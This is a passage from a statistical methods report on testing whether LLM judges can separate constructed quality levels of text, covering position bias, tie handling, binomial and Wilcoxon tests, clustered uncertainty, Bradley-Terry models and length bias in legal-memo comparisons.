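The pairs of summaries on which the verdict flipped were barely more similar in wording or structure than the others. Zarei and colleagues suggest that a judge falls back on position when it has to choose and finds little difference in quality. Adjacent levels are closely matched on purpose, so checking them is likely to provoke this behaviour. Consistent with this, Norman and colleagues found that the median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder questions of *JudgeBench*. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder set, so strong judges may be less affected.

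The same model can favour the first text in one study and the second in another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, it picked the second text in both orders 273 times and the first 27 times. The layout of the prompt may explain part of this difference. Zarei and colleagues placed the article either before or after the two summaries, and judges favoured the summary next to the article in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second for 1%. With the article last, it chose the first for 7% and the second for 26%.

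In Yang and colleagues' prompt, the reference documents come immediately before Candidate A. If the pattern from news summaries carried over to legal memos, Candidate A would have an advantage, and it would matter a great deal which level was usually in that position. This is a guess, since Zarei and colleagues tested neither GPT-5.4 nor long legal answers.

Asking the judge the same question several times doesn't expose position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B was the most biased judge in Norman and colleagues' test, yet its verdicts were nearly identical on repeated runs. Its reliability was 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

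The researcher has to decide how to count pairs whose two verdicts conflict. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) follows a common rule and records a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. For example, out of 100 pairs, a judge might pick the higher level both times in 42, the lower level both times in 18, and a different level each time in 40. The strict rule gives a win rate of 42%, splitting each conflict evenly gives 62%, and dropping the conflicts gives 70%. Under the strict rule, a judge that can't tell the levels apart would score below 50%, because conflicts don't count as wins, so the researcher should compare the 42 wins with the 18 losses instead.

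### Ties

Allowing ties lets a judge report that it sees no difference instead of choosing by position, but judges use the option at very different rates. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) asked four judges to compare passages from experimental text generators, some of them incoherent by design. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could answer that A was better, B was better, both were good or both were bad. On the same schedule of comparisons, MiniMax-M3 declined to pick a winner 93% of the time, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano each 58%, and Nemotron-3-Ultra 22%.

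MiniMax-M3 nearly always answered "both bad", which may have been true, but two bad texts can still differ in quality. If each tie counts as half a win, a judge that ties 93% of the time can't produce a win rate above 53.5%. Franca and Tong turned the verdicts into ratings, and MiniMax-M3's were so close together that a generator stringing together common words at random came third out of 21 sources. Nemotron's ratings correlated reasonably well with those of nine human readers (0.67), while MiniMax-M3's hardly correlated with them. A separation check that uses MiniMax-M3 and these four options could easily fail to tell apart levels that differ a great deal.

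Yang and colleagues' wording is stricter because it reserves "equal" for answers that are indistinguishable, which should discourage ties. GPT-5, an earlier model from the same developer, almost always chose one of the two texts in Landesberg's direct comparisons, although the prompt allowed ties. GPT-5.4 may have answered "equal" just as rarely, but Landesberg's result comes from a different model and different texts, so it is much weaker evidence than a count of GPT-5.4's own ties.

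Offering a tie option can change a judge's verdicts even if the judge almost never uses it. When Zarei and colleagues offered DeepSeek-V3.1 an "Equal" verdict with the article first, it used the option in only 1 of 1,200 pairs, but the share of pairs with conflicting verdicts between the two orders rose from 53% to 70%. Across all judges and layouts, adding the option to a plain question about overall quality increased conflicts in six of eight cases. Some of these were milder conflicts, in which the judge picked a winner in one order and called a tie in the other.

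The tie option worked better when combined with a written analysis. Zarei and colleagues had the judges assess the summaries on four criteria, write an analysis for each criterion, and only then choose. This cut conflicting verdicts by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same criteria without either change. But much of the new consistency came from ties. The judges called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of the comparisons, and picked the same winner both times on only 9% to 29%. That may be too cautious for a check meant to detect a modest difference.

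A tie is hard to interpret. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between pairs with the same content, where a tie means the judge has correctly ignored a superficial difference, and pairs with a moderate gap in quality, where a tie means the judge has missed a real difference. With constructed levels, the researcher doesn't yet know which kind of pair the judge is comparing. Control pairs, made of two texts from the same task and level, can help. If the judge ties excellent and good texts as often as it ties two excellent texts, then probably either the texts don't differ enough or the judge can't detect the difference.

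Researchers also count ties in different ways. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses human preference data to compare dropping ties, giving each side half a vote, and counting ties against one side. Ties were most common when the two sides were closely matched, so dropping them removed many of the comparisons that showed how small the difference was. The paper still drops ties in its main analysis and describes the result as a best case.

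For the legal memos, how ties are counted could change the reported win rate of 69% by several points. Suppose 10 of the 31 comparisons the excellent answer didn't win were ties. Counting ties as losses for the excellent answer gives the reported 69%, counting each as half a win gives 74%, and dropping them gives 77%. If there were no ties, all three methods would give 69%.

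## How is separation tested statistically?

A judge that can't tell two levels apart will still pick the higher one about half the time, so the simplest test asks how often luck would produce a count as high as the judge's. If each of *n* comparisons is a fair coin flip, the probability of *k* or more wins for the higher level is

P(*X* ≥ *k*) = [C(*n*, *k*) + C(*n*, *k* + 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2ⁿ,

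where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* comparisons out of *n*. This is the binomial test, and the probability is its p-value. GPT-5.4's 69 wins out of 100 for excellent over good legal memos would come up by luck about once in 11,000 tries, and its 67 out of 100 for good over intermediate about once in 2,300. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for either count, as long as the comparisons are independent.

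### Whether a gap exists and how large it is

A tiny p-value is strong evidence that a gap exists, but it doesn't show that the gap is large. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05, usually counting equally lopsided results in either direction. With 50 comparisons, that takes 33 wins, the threshold in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. With 100 it takes 61, and with 10,000 it takes 5,100. A 51% win rate over 10,000 comparisons would be fairly convincing evidence that the levels differ, but it would also show that the judge can barely tell them apart.

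A confidence interval is more informative about size. The Wilson interval contains every true win rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with the observed share *p̂*, i.e. every *p* for which

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The 95% interval runs from about 59% to 77% for 69 wins out of 100, and from about 57% to 75% for 67 wins. Both intervals exclude 50%, but they are wide. If a judge recognises the better answer in some pairs and guesses on the rest, a 59% win rate corresponds to recognising it in about 19% of all pairs, and a 77% win rate to about 54%. The intervals also overlap almost completely, so the counts don't show which of the two steps is larger.

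Ties make the size even more uncertain, because the win rate depends on how they are counted. Ties can be dropped or split evenly, and *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) also lists the option of adding a full win to both sides. If 11 of the 100 comparisons between excellent and good were ties, dropping them would leave 69 wins out of 89, or 78%, while adding a win to both sides would give 80 out of 111, or 72%. Dropping ties is fine for testing whether a gap exists, because a tie favours neither level, but the 78% describes only the pairs in which the judge picked a winner.

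### Comparisons that share a task

The binomial test treats 100 comparisons as 100 separate pieces of evidence. Suppose 20 of them concern the same services agreement, and Claude's excellent answers tended to catch a clause that its good answers missed. The judge will probably prefer the excellent answer in most of those 20 for the same reason.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values of language models, describes the mistake of pooling such results as if they were independent. It also gives a formula from survey sampling for the damage, the design effect:

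DEFF = 1 + ρ(*n̄* − 1).

Here *n̄* is the average number of comparisons per task and ρ is the correlation between results from the same task. Dividing the number of comparisons by DEFF gives the number of independent comparisons that would carry the same information. Nobody has published ρ for GPT-5.4's check, but a value of 0.2 illustrates how much the spread over tasks could matter:

| 100 comparisons spread over | DEFF | Effective number | 95% interval for a win rate of 69% |
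|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks | 1.5 | 68 | 57% to 79% |
| 10 tasks | 2.8 | 36 | 53% to 82% |
| 5 tasks | 4.8 | 21 | 48% to 85% |

With only five tasks, the same 69 wins would no longer rule out a judge that guesses.

Reusing an answer in several comparisons also makes their results dependent. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), an LLM judge scored the output of several cheaper versions of a model against that of the full model. In a pilot with one reference answer per prompt, the results for different versions had a correlation of 0.49, because a weak reference answer made every version look better. Averaging two reference answers reduced the correlation to 0.12. With 50 answers per level, a researcher checking legal memos can avoid this dependence by using each answer once.

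A pair shown in both orders is still one observation. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) treat the task as the unit of sampling and never count reversed presentations or repeated calls as independent observations.

A common remedy is a task-level bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling whole tasks:

1. Draw 30 tasks at random from the 30 in the check, with replacement, so that some come up twice and others not at all.
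2. For each task drawn, keep all of its comparisons together.
3. Calculate the win rate.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters in this way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses a formula that gives a similar result. For every pair of results from the same cluster, the formula multiplies their differences from the overall mean, then adds these products to the ordinary variance. If results in a cluster tend to be high or low together, most of the products are positive and the error bar grows.

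For their main study, Yang and colleagues resampled the lawyers first and then the tasks each lawyer had completed. The separation check has just one judge, so only the tasks can be resampled.

Thirty tasks is rather few for these methods. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) similarly warns about error bars that rely on the normal curve when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

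A cruder but safer option is to reduce each task to one result and run the binomial test on tasks. In the main study, for example, good ranked above intermediate in 26 of 30 tasks when GPT-5.4's verdicts were pooled. A result at least that strong would occur by chance about once in 34,000 tries. Excellent ranked above good in only 17 of 30 tasks, and chance would produce a result at least that strong 29% of the time. With that study's prompt, the judge clearly separated the lower two levels, but its separation of the upper two could easily be due to chance.

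### How many comparisons are enough?

A researcher can calculate the required number in advance. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size. For 80% power with a two-sided 5% test, the number of independent comparisons needed to tell a true win rate *p* from 50% is approximately

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]².

This gives about 194 comparisons for a true win rate of 60%, about 52 for 69%, and nearly 800 for 55%. A check with 100 comparisons is therefore large enough to detect gaps like the ones GPT-5.4 found, but could easily miss one with a 60% win rate.

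Extra comparisons on the same tasks may not solve this problem. Under the design-effect formula, the effective number of comparisons cannot exceed the number of tasks divided by ρ. With 30 tasks and a ρ of 0.2, the limit is 150, which is short of the 194 required. The researcher would need more tasks, e.g. 91 with three comparisons each.

This ceiling applies if the researcher wants to generalize from the 30 tasks to legal tasks in general. If the claim is only that the levels differ on these 30 tasks, more comparisons on them help.

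### From two win rates to a single scale

The win rates for the two adjacent steps also imply a win rate for excellent over intermediate, if we assume that all three levels lie on one scale. The Bradley-Terry model gives each level *i* a strength θᵢ and sets

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(θᵢ) / [exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)].

The odds that *i* beats *j* are then exp(θᵢ − θⱼ), so the odds for the two steps multiply. They are 69/31 ≈ 2.23 for excellent over good and 67/33 ≈ 2.03 for good over intermediate. Their product is about 4.52, so the predicted win rate for excellent over intermediate is 4.52/5.52, or roughly 82%. With sampling error in both counts, the prediction could range from about 71% to 89%.

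Yang and colleagues' separation check covered only adjacent levels, so nobody has tested this prediction with the check's prompt. A result near 82% would support the idea that the levels lie on one scale. A lower result would be harder to interpret, because the calculation also assumes that the gaps are the same size in every task. Suppose the win rate for both steps is 88% in half of the tasks and 50% in the other half. Each step then averages 69%, which would imply 83% for excellent over intermediate. But the actual win rate would be 98% in the first half and 50% in the second, which averages 74%.

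The basic model also doesn't account for ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two extensions that do. In the Rao-Kupper model, the judge declares a tie if it perceives a difference below some threshold, while the Davidson model adds a parameter for how common ties are. A more elaborate model isn't always better. In *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model*, which compares machine-learning algorithms, the Davidson model fitted the data significantly worse than simple rules for counting ties.

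### Verdicts that go in circles

A judge may prefer an excellent answer to a good one, the good one to an intermediate one, and the intermediate one to the excellent one. No set of strengths can reproduce these intransitive verdicts. They could arise if the judge rewards depth when comparing the excellent answer with the good one, but brevity when comparing the excellent answer with the intermediate one.

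In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles in verdicts on the output of three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were cyclic on 4% of instructions when the models clearly differed in ability, and on 8% when they were close competitors. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the share was 21% to 23% however far apart the models were. Deciding the three comparisons by coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time, which fits the researchers' suggestion that GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't see the differences in quality. They also measured a milder failure, in which the verdicts give a consistent order but the win rates don't match those implied by Bradley-Terry.

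Both judges are old, but newer ones have the problem too. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 models compare six answers to each of 650 questions, in all pairs and both orders. They counted how many verdicts would have to change to make a valid ranking. The judges were about 200% more inconsistent when a single model had written all six answers than when six models of very different ability had. Even the best judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Quality levels constructed with one model resemble the harder, single-model condition. When the judges wrote their own rubric for each question before comparing answers, 11% fewer verdicts would have had to change.

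Some cycles come from noise alone. If each verdict were an independent draw with win rates of 69%, 67% and 82%, about 17% of triples would be cyclic even if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues found no cycles between models after averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions and both presentation orders.

Verdicts can still form a cycle after averaging. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that fitting Bradley-Terry to cyclic verdicts forces them into a consistent order and may distort the ranking. In an extreme case, excellent beats good, good beats intermediate and intermediate beats excellent, each with a win rate of 69%. Every level then wins half of its comparisons overall, so the fitted model gives all three the same strength. A researcher who looked only at the fitted strengths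 would conclude that the judge cannot tell the levels apart. Reporting the three observed win rates next to the fitted ones would reveal the cycle.

### Why a high correlation can hide weak separation

Researchers often summarise recovery with a rank correlation instead of a win rate. They pool all the verdicts on a task, rank the levels by fitted strength, and compare this ranking with the intended one. For three levels without ties, Spearman's coefficient is

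*r* = 1 − (*d*₁² + *d*₂² + *d*₃²)/4,

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between a level's intended rank and its recovered rank. Only four values are possible:

- 1 if the order is right.
- 0.5 if two adjacent levels have swapped places.
- −0.5 if the top level has dropped to the bottom or the bottom level has risen to the top, with the other two still in order.
- −1 if the order is reversed.

The coefficient doesn't depend on the margin by which one level beat another. A task on which "excellent" beat "good" by nine votes to eight counts the same as one on which "excellent" won all 17 votes.

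Pooling can therefore turn weak individual judgments into a nearly perfect correlation. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study preferred the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons, yet the average correlation over the 30 tasks was 0.908. They made 1,530 comparisons, an average of 17 for each pair of levels on each task. If 17 people vote independently and each is right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right with probability

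P(*X* ≥ 9) ≈ 93%, where *X* is the number of correct votes.

With enough votes, even weak judges look excellent. If voters are independent and each is right about two-thirds of the time, a majority of five is right 79% of the time, and a majority of 51 is right 99% of the time. With 501 voters, the majority is right about 99% of the time even if each voter is right just 55% of the time.

It seems reasonable to assume that the lawyers' votes are independent. Independent voters who are each right 66.9% of the time should agree in 55.7% of cases, and pairs of lawyers comparing the same levels on the same task, usually with different texts, agreed in 55.3%.

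It is much less reasonable when one LLM judge answers the same question repeatedly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* asked two small OpenAI models for 50 verdicts on each pair of answers, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. On average, the majority of 11 verdicts was enough to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. But the majority only shows which answer the judge usually picks. If the judge has a consistent bias, more verdicts make the biased result more certain.

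Yang and colleagues recommend the pooled correlation for large-scale benchmarking, where many judgments will be combined anyway, and the win rate for ordering a few texts once. A separation check needs to show how far apart the levels are, so it should report the win rate. The correlation can be 1 even when the levels are barely distinguishable.

### Testing scores instead of choices

If the judge scores each text separately, the researcher can turn the scores into wins and losses and use the binomial test, but this ignores the size of the differences. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test keeps some of that information. It drops pairs with equal scores, ranks the rest by the absolute difference between their scores, and adds up the ranks of the pairs in which the better text scored higher.

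Suppose a judge scores six texts and a damaged version of each. The originals lead by 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 points in five pairs and trail by 1 point in the sixth. When the differences are ranked by size, the ranks in favour of the originals add up to 20 out of a possible 21. If the signs were random, only 2 of the 64 possible patterns would give a sum of 20 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 0.03. The binomial test uses only the number of wins, five out of six, and gives 0.11.

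The *DHP Benchmark* of Wang and colleagues uses the one-sided Wilcoxon test to measure whether LLM judges give lower scores to deliberately damaged texts. Because the test uses only differences within pairs, a generally generous judge has no advantage over a harsh one. The researchers then convert the p-value into a discernment score,

*D* = log₀.₀₅ *p* = ln *p* / ln 0.05.

A p-value of 0.05 gives a *D* of 1, 0.0025 gives 2, and 0.000125 gives 3. A judge with a *D* below 1 hasn't given the damaged texts significantly lower scores.

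When a judge scores several criteria, such as fluency and coherence, the p-values have to be combined. With weights *w*ⱼ for how much experts expected the damage to affect each criterion, the combined value is

*p* = 1 / (*w*₁/*p*₁ + *w*₂/*p*₂ + …).

The weights add up to 1, so this is a weighted harmonic mean, and small p-values on the relevant criteria dominate it. The unweighted version needs more caution because, as printed, it omits the weights instead of making them equal. Four criteria with unremarkable p-values of 0.2 therefore combine to 0.05, which is just enough for a *D* of 1. With equal weights, they would combine to 0.2, and *D* would be 0.54.

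A larger problem is that *D*, like the p-value, depends on both effect size and sample size. If a judge has a win rate of exactly 60%, converting its one-sided binomial p-value in the same way gives a *D* of about 1.2 with 100 comparisons and about 3.4 with 400, though the judge is no better at telling the texts apart. *D* can fairly rank judges that scored the same set of texts, but it doesn't measure the size of a gap and can't be used to compare results from sets of different sizes.

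### Controls

Same-level control pairs can expose faults in a check that would produce a convincing win rate even if the levels didn't differ. The researcher takes two excellent answers to the same task, labels one "higher" at random, and runs the pair through the same procedure as the other pairs. If the procedure is sound, the "higher" answers should win half the time, however biased the judge is. A clear departure from 50% means the label is affecting the result, perhaps because the code always puts the "higher" answer first.

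Kaplan ran this kind of control with scores. The unmodified model answered each of 220 prompts twice, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers on a seven-point scale. The average difference between the first and second answers was −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08. Another control used a different generation method that should in theory have produced text of exactly the same quality. It exposed two defects in Kaplan's software.

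A result that isn't significantly different from 50% doesn't prove an even split. If 100 control pairs divide 50 to 50, the 95% interval still runs from about 40% to 60%. Kaplan's solution is to choose in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, and to claim equivalence only if the whole 90% interval lies within that margin. Showing that the win rate is between 45% and 55% takes about 270 control pairs, even if they split evenly.

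An even split also doesn't show that the judge is indifferent. Usami and colleagues gave three small models 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist of requirements, and showed each pair in both orders:

| Judge | Same answer won both times | Same position won both times | Tie in one order only | Tie in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
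| Qwen 2.5 14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

With random labels and a balanced order, all three judges would be expected to produce an even split, even though they behaved very differently. An easier control, using pairs of identical texts, would have missed the problem, because all three judges correctly declared a tie on all 40 pairs. Qwen 2.5 14B's stable preferences aren't necessarily mistakes, since two answers that meet the same checklist, or two excellent memos, can still differ in quality.

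Same-level pairs show whether a check raises false alarms, but a judge that always declares a tie would pass them. Anchors, which are texts of known high or low quality, test whether the judge can detect a real difference. If a judge separates the anchors but not the adjacent levels, the levels are probably too close together for that judge. If it can't separate the anchors, its failure to separate the levels is weak evidence about the texts.

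*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, August 2026) studied how judges react to seeing other people's opinions of an answer. Its anchors were known-correct and known-wrong answers to benchmark questions, which four small open-weight judges rated from 1 to 5. Without seeing the official answer, the judges gave the correct answers 3.91 on average and the wrong ones 2.32. With it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. The statistical model that combined the ratings had converged well, meaning that its estimates were stable, but this did not show how poorly the judges separated right from wrong without the official answer.

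Anchors like these are usually much further apart than adjacent levels, so telling them apart is an easy test. Usami and colleagues built a finer test from pairs of answers in which one met between one and five more requirements than the other. With a gap of one requirement, Llama 3.1 8B picked the better answer 61% of the time and Qwen 2.5 32B 94%. With a gap of five, all three judges were right every time. A stricter prompt stopped Qwen 2.5 32B from picking a winner between answers that met the same requirements, but it also cut the model's accuracy on one-requirement gaps from 94% to 50%, because the model labeled many of those pairs as ties.

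## Could the judge be responding to length or presentation?

An instruction to write a better answer tends to produce a longer one. The prompt for the legal memos fixed the layout and instructed Claude to be concise at every level, but Yang and colleagues still found that excellent answers were on average longer than good ones, and good ones longer than intermediate ones, in all 30 tasks. In the median task, excellent answers were 1.38 times as long as good ones and 1.99 times as long as intermediate ones, and good answers were 1.41 times as long as intermediate ones. This is unsurprising because the quality profile called for completeness, second-order effects and competing readings, which all take words. Longer memos also have room for more headings and table rows, and a profile that rewards taking a position can make the tone more confident whether or not the position is right.

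The higher-level answer is almost always the longer one in this material, including in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. The lawyers picked the higher level 66.9% of the time, and GPT-5.4 picked it 69% and 67% of the time in the separation check, so neither always chose the longer answer. But a mild preference for length would be enough to pass the check, since a judge that picked the longer answer in 69% of pairs and ignored everything else would have a win rate of about 69%.

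Yang and colleagues found no clear trend in how often the lawyers preferred the higher-level memo as the gap in word count grew (p = 0.206). They split the comparisons into quarters by the size of that gap. The higher level won 64.0% of the time in the quarter with the smallest gaps (3 to 337 words), 67.1% and 70.7% in the next two, and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest (962 to 3,171 words). This only tests whether a bigger gap matters more, so length may still have affected the verdicts if readers respond to which memo is longer, regardless of by how much.

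Statistically adjusting for length can't settle the question either, because the longer answer came from the lower level in only about 11 of the 1,530 comparisons. The researchers had to write new texts to separate length from quality level.

### Reversing the lengths

For each pair they tested, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent answer and replaced the good or intermediate one with a longer version:

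1. Count the words in the excellent answer, *w*ᴇ, and in the lower-level answer, *w*ʙ.
2. Set a target of *T* = 2*w*ᴇ − *w*ʙ words for the new lower-level answer. The gap keeps its size but changes direction. If the excellent answer has 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the target is 3,000.
3. Have Claude write the lower-level answer again, with the same prompt plus a request for that many words.
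4. Accept the first complete answer that is within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent one. If an answer misses, adjust the requested number and try again.
5. Show the new pair, in random order, to the lawyer who judged the original pair.

Twelve lawyers made 300 of these judgments:

| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent won, original lengths | Excellent won, reversed lengths | Drop in points (95% interval) |
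|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent vs intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Excellent vs good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

With the lengths reversed, the lawyers preferred the answer from the lower level more often than the excellent one.

The experiment would be stronger with a control in which the lawyers judged new lower-level answers of the *original* length. Without one, the drop includes any effect of seeing the same excellent answer twice, though that is unlikely to explain much of a 27-point drop. More importantly for this report, the researchers reversed the lengths only for lawyers, and nobody has published how far GPT-5.4's 69% would fall.

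### Splitting the preference into two parts

Yang and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much of the lawyers' preference goes with length. Let *L* be the advantage that the excellent answer gets from being longer, and *Q* the advantage it gets from everything else. Reversing the lengths turns *L* from a help into a handicap:

p(before) = 0.5 + *Q* + *L*

p(after) = 0.5 + *Q* − *L*

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *Q*, and adding them removes *L*:

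*L* = [p(before) − p(after)] / 2 = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points

*Q* = [p(before) + p(after)] / 2 − 0.5 = 57.0 − 50 = 7.0 points

About 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance is therefore associated with length. The 95% interval is 5.7 to 20.5 points for *L* and 0.7 to 13.2 for *Q*. These intervals account for differences between lawyers but not for similarities between judgments on the same task, so the real uncertainty is probably larger, and a slightly wider interval for *Q* would include zero.

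The model assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the two parts simply add up. It also assumes that *Q* stays the same when Claude rewrites the lower-level answer, which is the hardest assumption to defend. An intermediate memo rewritten at three times its length will probably contain some analysis that the original lacked. Suppose this reduces the excellent answer's real advantage by δ points. Then

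p(after) = 0.5 + *Q* − δ − *L*,

and the formulas return *L* + δ/2 and *Q* − δ/2 instead of *L* and *Q*. If δ were 10 points, the true values would be 8.3 for length and 12.0 for the rest. If stretching the memo made it worse, so that δ were −10, they would be 18.3 and 2.0. The experiment doesn't measure δ.

The same difficulty applies to the original pairs. An excellent memo on a change of control may be longer because it mentions that the clause omits asset sales, and a lawyer who prefers it for that sentence is judging well. Yang and colleagues also note that legal quality often lies in edge cases and attention to detail, which take space. The 66% is therefore the share of the preference *associated* with length, and nobody knows how much of it is bias.

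The model also implies a win rate of 57.0% overall, and 54.6% for excellent against good, when both answers in a pair are the same length. If an LLM judge had the same 54.6% win rate, a check on length-matched answers would need about 920 independent comparisons for 80% power, while the original check used 100.

### Predicting verdicts from surface features

Another way to check for shallow judging is to test whether surface features alone can predict the verdicts. Yang and colleagues fitted models to differences in word count, sentence length, word length, two readability formulas, and the number of headings and list items. They tested each model on tasks not used to fit it and measured AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen comparison that text A won than to one it lost. An AUC of 0.50 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.67 for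 the lawyers' verdicts, 0.57 for GPT-5.4's and 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini's.

GPT-5.4-mini also recovered the constructed order better than GPT-5.4 did in the main study, with a win rate of 70.2% against 59.9%. The smaller model may have done better because it relied on length, but the AUC can't prove this. Word count tracks the level so closely in these memos that even a flawless judge's choices would be highly predictable from it. GPT-5.4's low AUC is more informative, because it suggests that these features, at least in simple combinations, had little to do with its choices.

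Tests on other material show that many judges favour longer text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same medical question ranked by the same judge, and found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places. Rubric scores rose with length too, so using a rubric doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. These are only associations, and longer medical answers may well be better. The results in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) are more worrying, because the preferred clinical answers were systematically longer but tended to score lower on the safety-critical parts of a rubric.

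Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried to separate the effect of padding from that of content by using two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, one answer was a version of the other expanded to about 2.8 times its length, and a fair judge should have called a tie. The score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In the second, the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one, and all five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. The second test is easy because a text that breaks off is easy to spot, but together the tests show that a judge can prefer complete answers without preferring padded ones.

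Layout had a larger effect than length in the same study. When two answers had identical content and only one used headings, bullets and other formatting, four of the five judges preferred the formatted one in 73% to 97% of 30 pairs. Two human readers preferred it 57% of the time on average. The fixed layout of the legal memos should reduce this problem, and recipes without a fixed layout are more exposed to it.

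Replacing the LLM judge with human readers would not remove the doubt about length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings of AI responses, at 5.56 rating points per standard deviation, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings.

All five of Soumik's judges are now old, and the best current ones may be less biased. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 with JEV, a much cheaper judge. JEV's accuracy was within about two points of GPT-6's on chat quality, but 13.5 points lower on pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborately written. Elaborate writing therefore probably misleads GPT-6 less often than it misleads JEV, though this comparison doesn't separate length from other features of style.

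### Missing or reversing a real difference

A judge's preference for presentation can also hide a real difference in quality. If the worse text is longer or more polished, the judge may fail to tell the levels apart or may prefer the worse one.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, had GPT-4o-mini summarise news articles under about 30 different instructions. Some asked for an accurate summary. Others asked it to alter facts subtly or to hint at a conspiracy that wasn't in the article. GPT-4o-mini also served as the judge, comparing the summaries in pairs, either with or without the article in its prompt. Each kind of summary got a score based on how often it won:

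| Kind of summary | Judge without the article | Judge with the article |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, by the model | 0.832 | 0.876 |
| Invented conspiracy | 0.777 | 0.703 |
| Altered facts | 0.672 | 0.324 |
| Low effort | 0.370 | 0.355 |
| Written by a human | 0.117 | 0.234 |

When the judge wasn't shown the article, it scored both kinds of fabricated summary far above the human ones. It couldn't detect a wrong number, so a fluent summary with altered facts looked nearly as good as an accurate one. When the judge was shown the article, the score for summaries with altered facts fell by half, but the conspiracy summaries still scored well above the human ones.

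Length may explain much of this. The human summaries averaged 43 words, while the model's accurate ones averaged 106. The prompt told the judge not to let length influence it. That instruction may have failed, or the judge may have penalized the human summaries for leaving things out rather than for being short. The judge did rank accurate summaries above fabricated ones from the same model, so it responded to quality to some extent, but it reversed the order where the more truthful text was also shorter.

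Without the source, the judge gave the manipulated and lazy texts higher average scores than the good-faith ones in three of ten kinds of material: literary translations, very short news summaries and peer reviews of scientific papers. With the source, it scored the good-faith texts higher in all ten, though only slightly for peer reviews. The peer-review reversal counts less against the judge because the "good-faith" group included reviews written to fuss over notation or demand unreasonable extra work.

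GPT-4o-mini is a weak judge by current standards, but stronger judges can also miss differences. Li and colleagues found that every LLM judge they tested performed near chance on prose with no reference answer, while reporting high confidence. A failed separation check can therefore mean that the judge is poor, and its stated confidence may not reveal this.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest precaution is a length-only baseline. The researcher counts how often the longer text comes from the higher level and reports that figure next to the judge's win rate. If the baseline is near 50%, a preference for length can't explain the separation. If it's 99.3%, as with the legal memos, the win rate alone can't rule out that explanation. The baseline can't show whether the judge relies on length, because it measures only the texts.

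Control pairs from the same quality level can help show whether the judge is responding to length. With 50 excellent answers to each task, a researcher can pair a long one with a short one from the same task and count how often the judge picks the longer one. If the longer answer wins about as often as excellent answers beat good ones, length or something that comes with it could account for the judge's entire preference for excellent over good.

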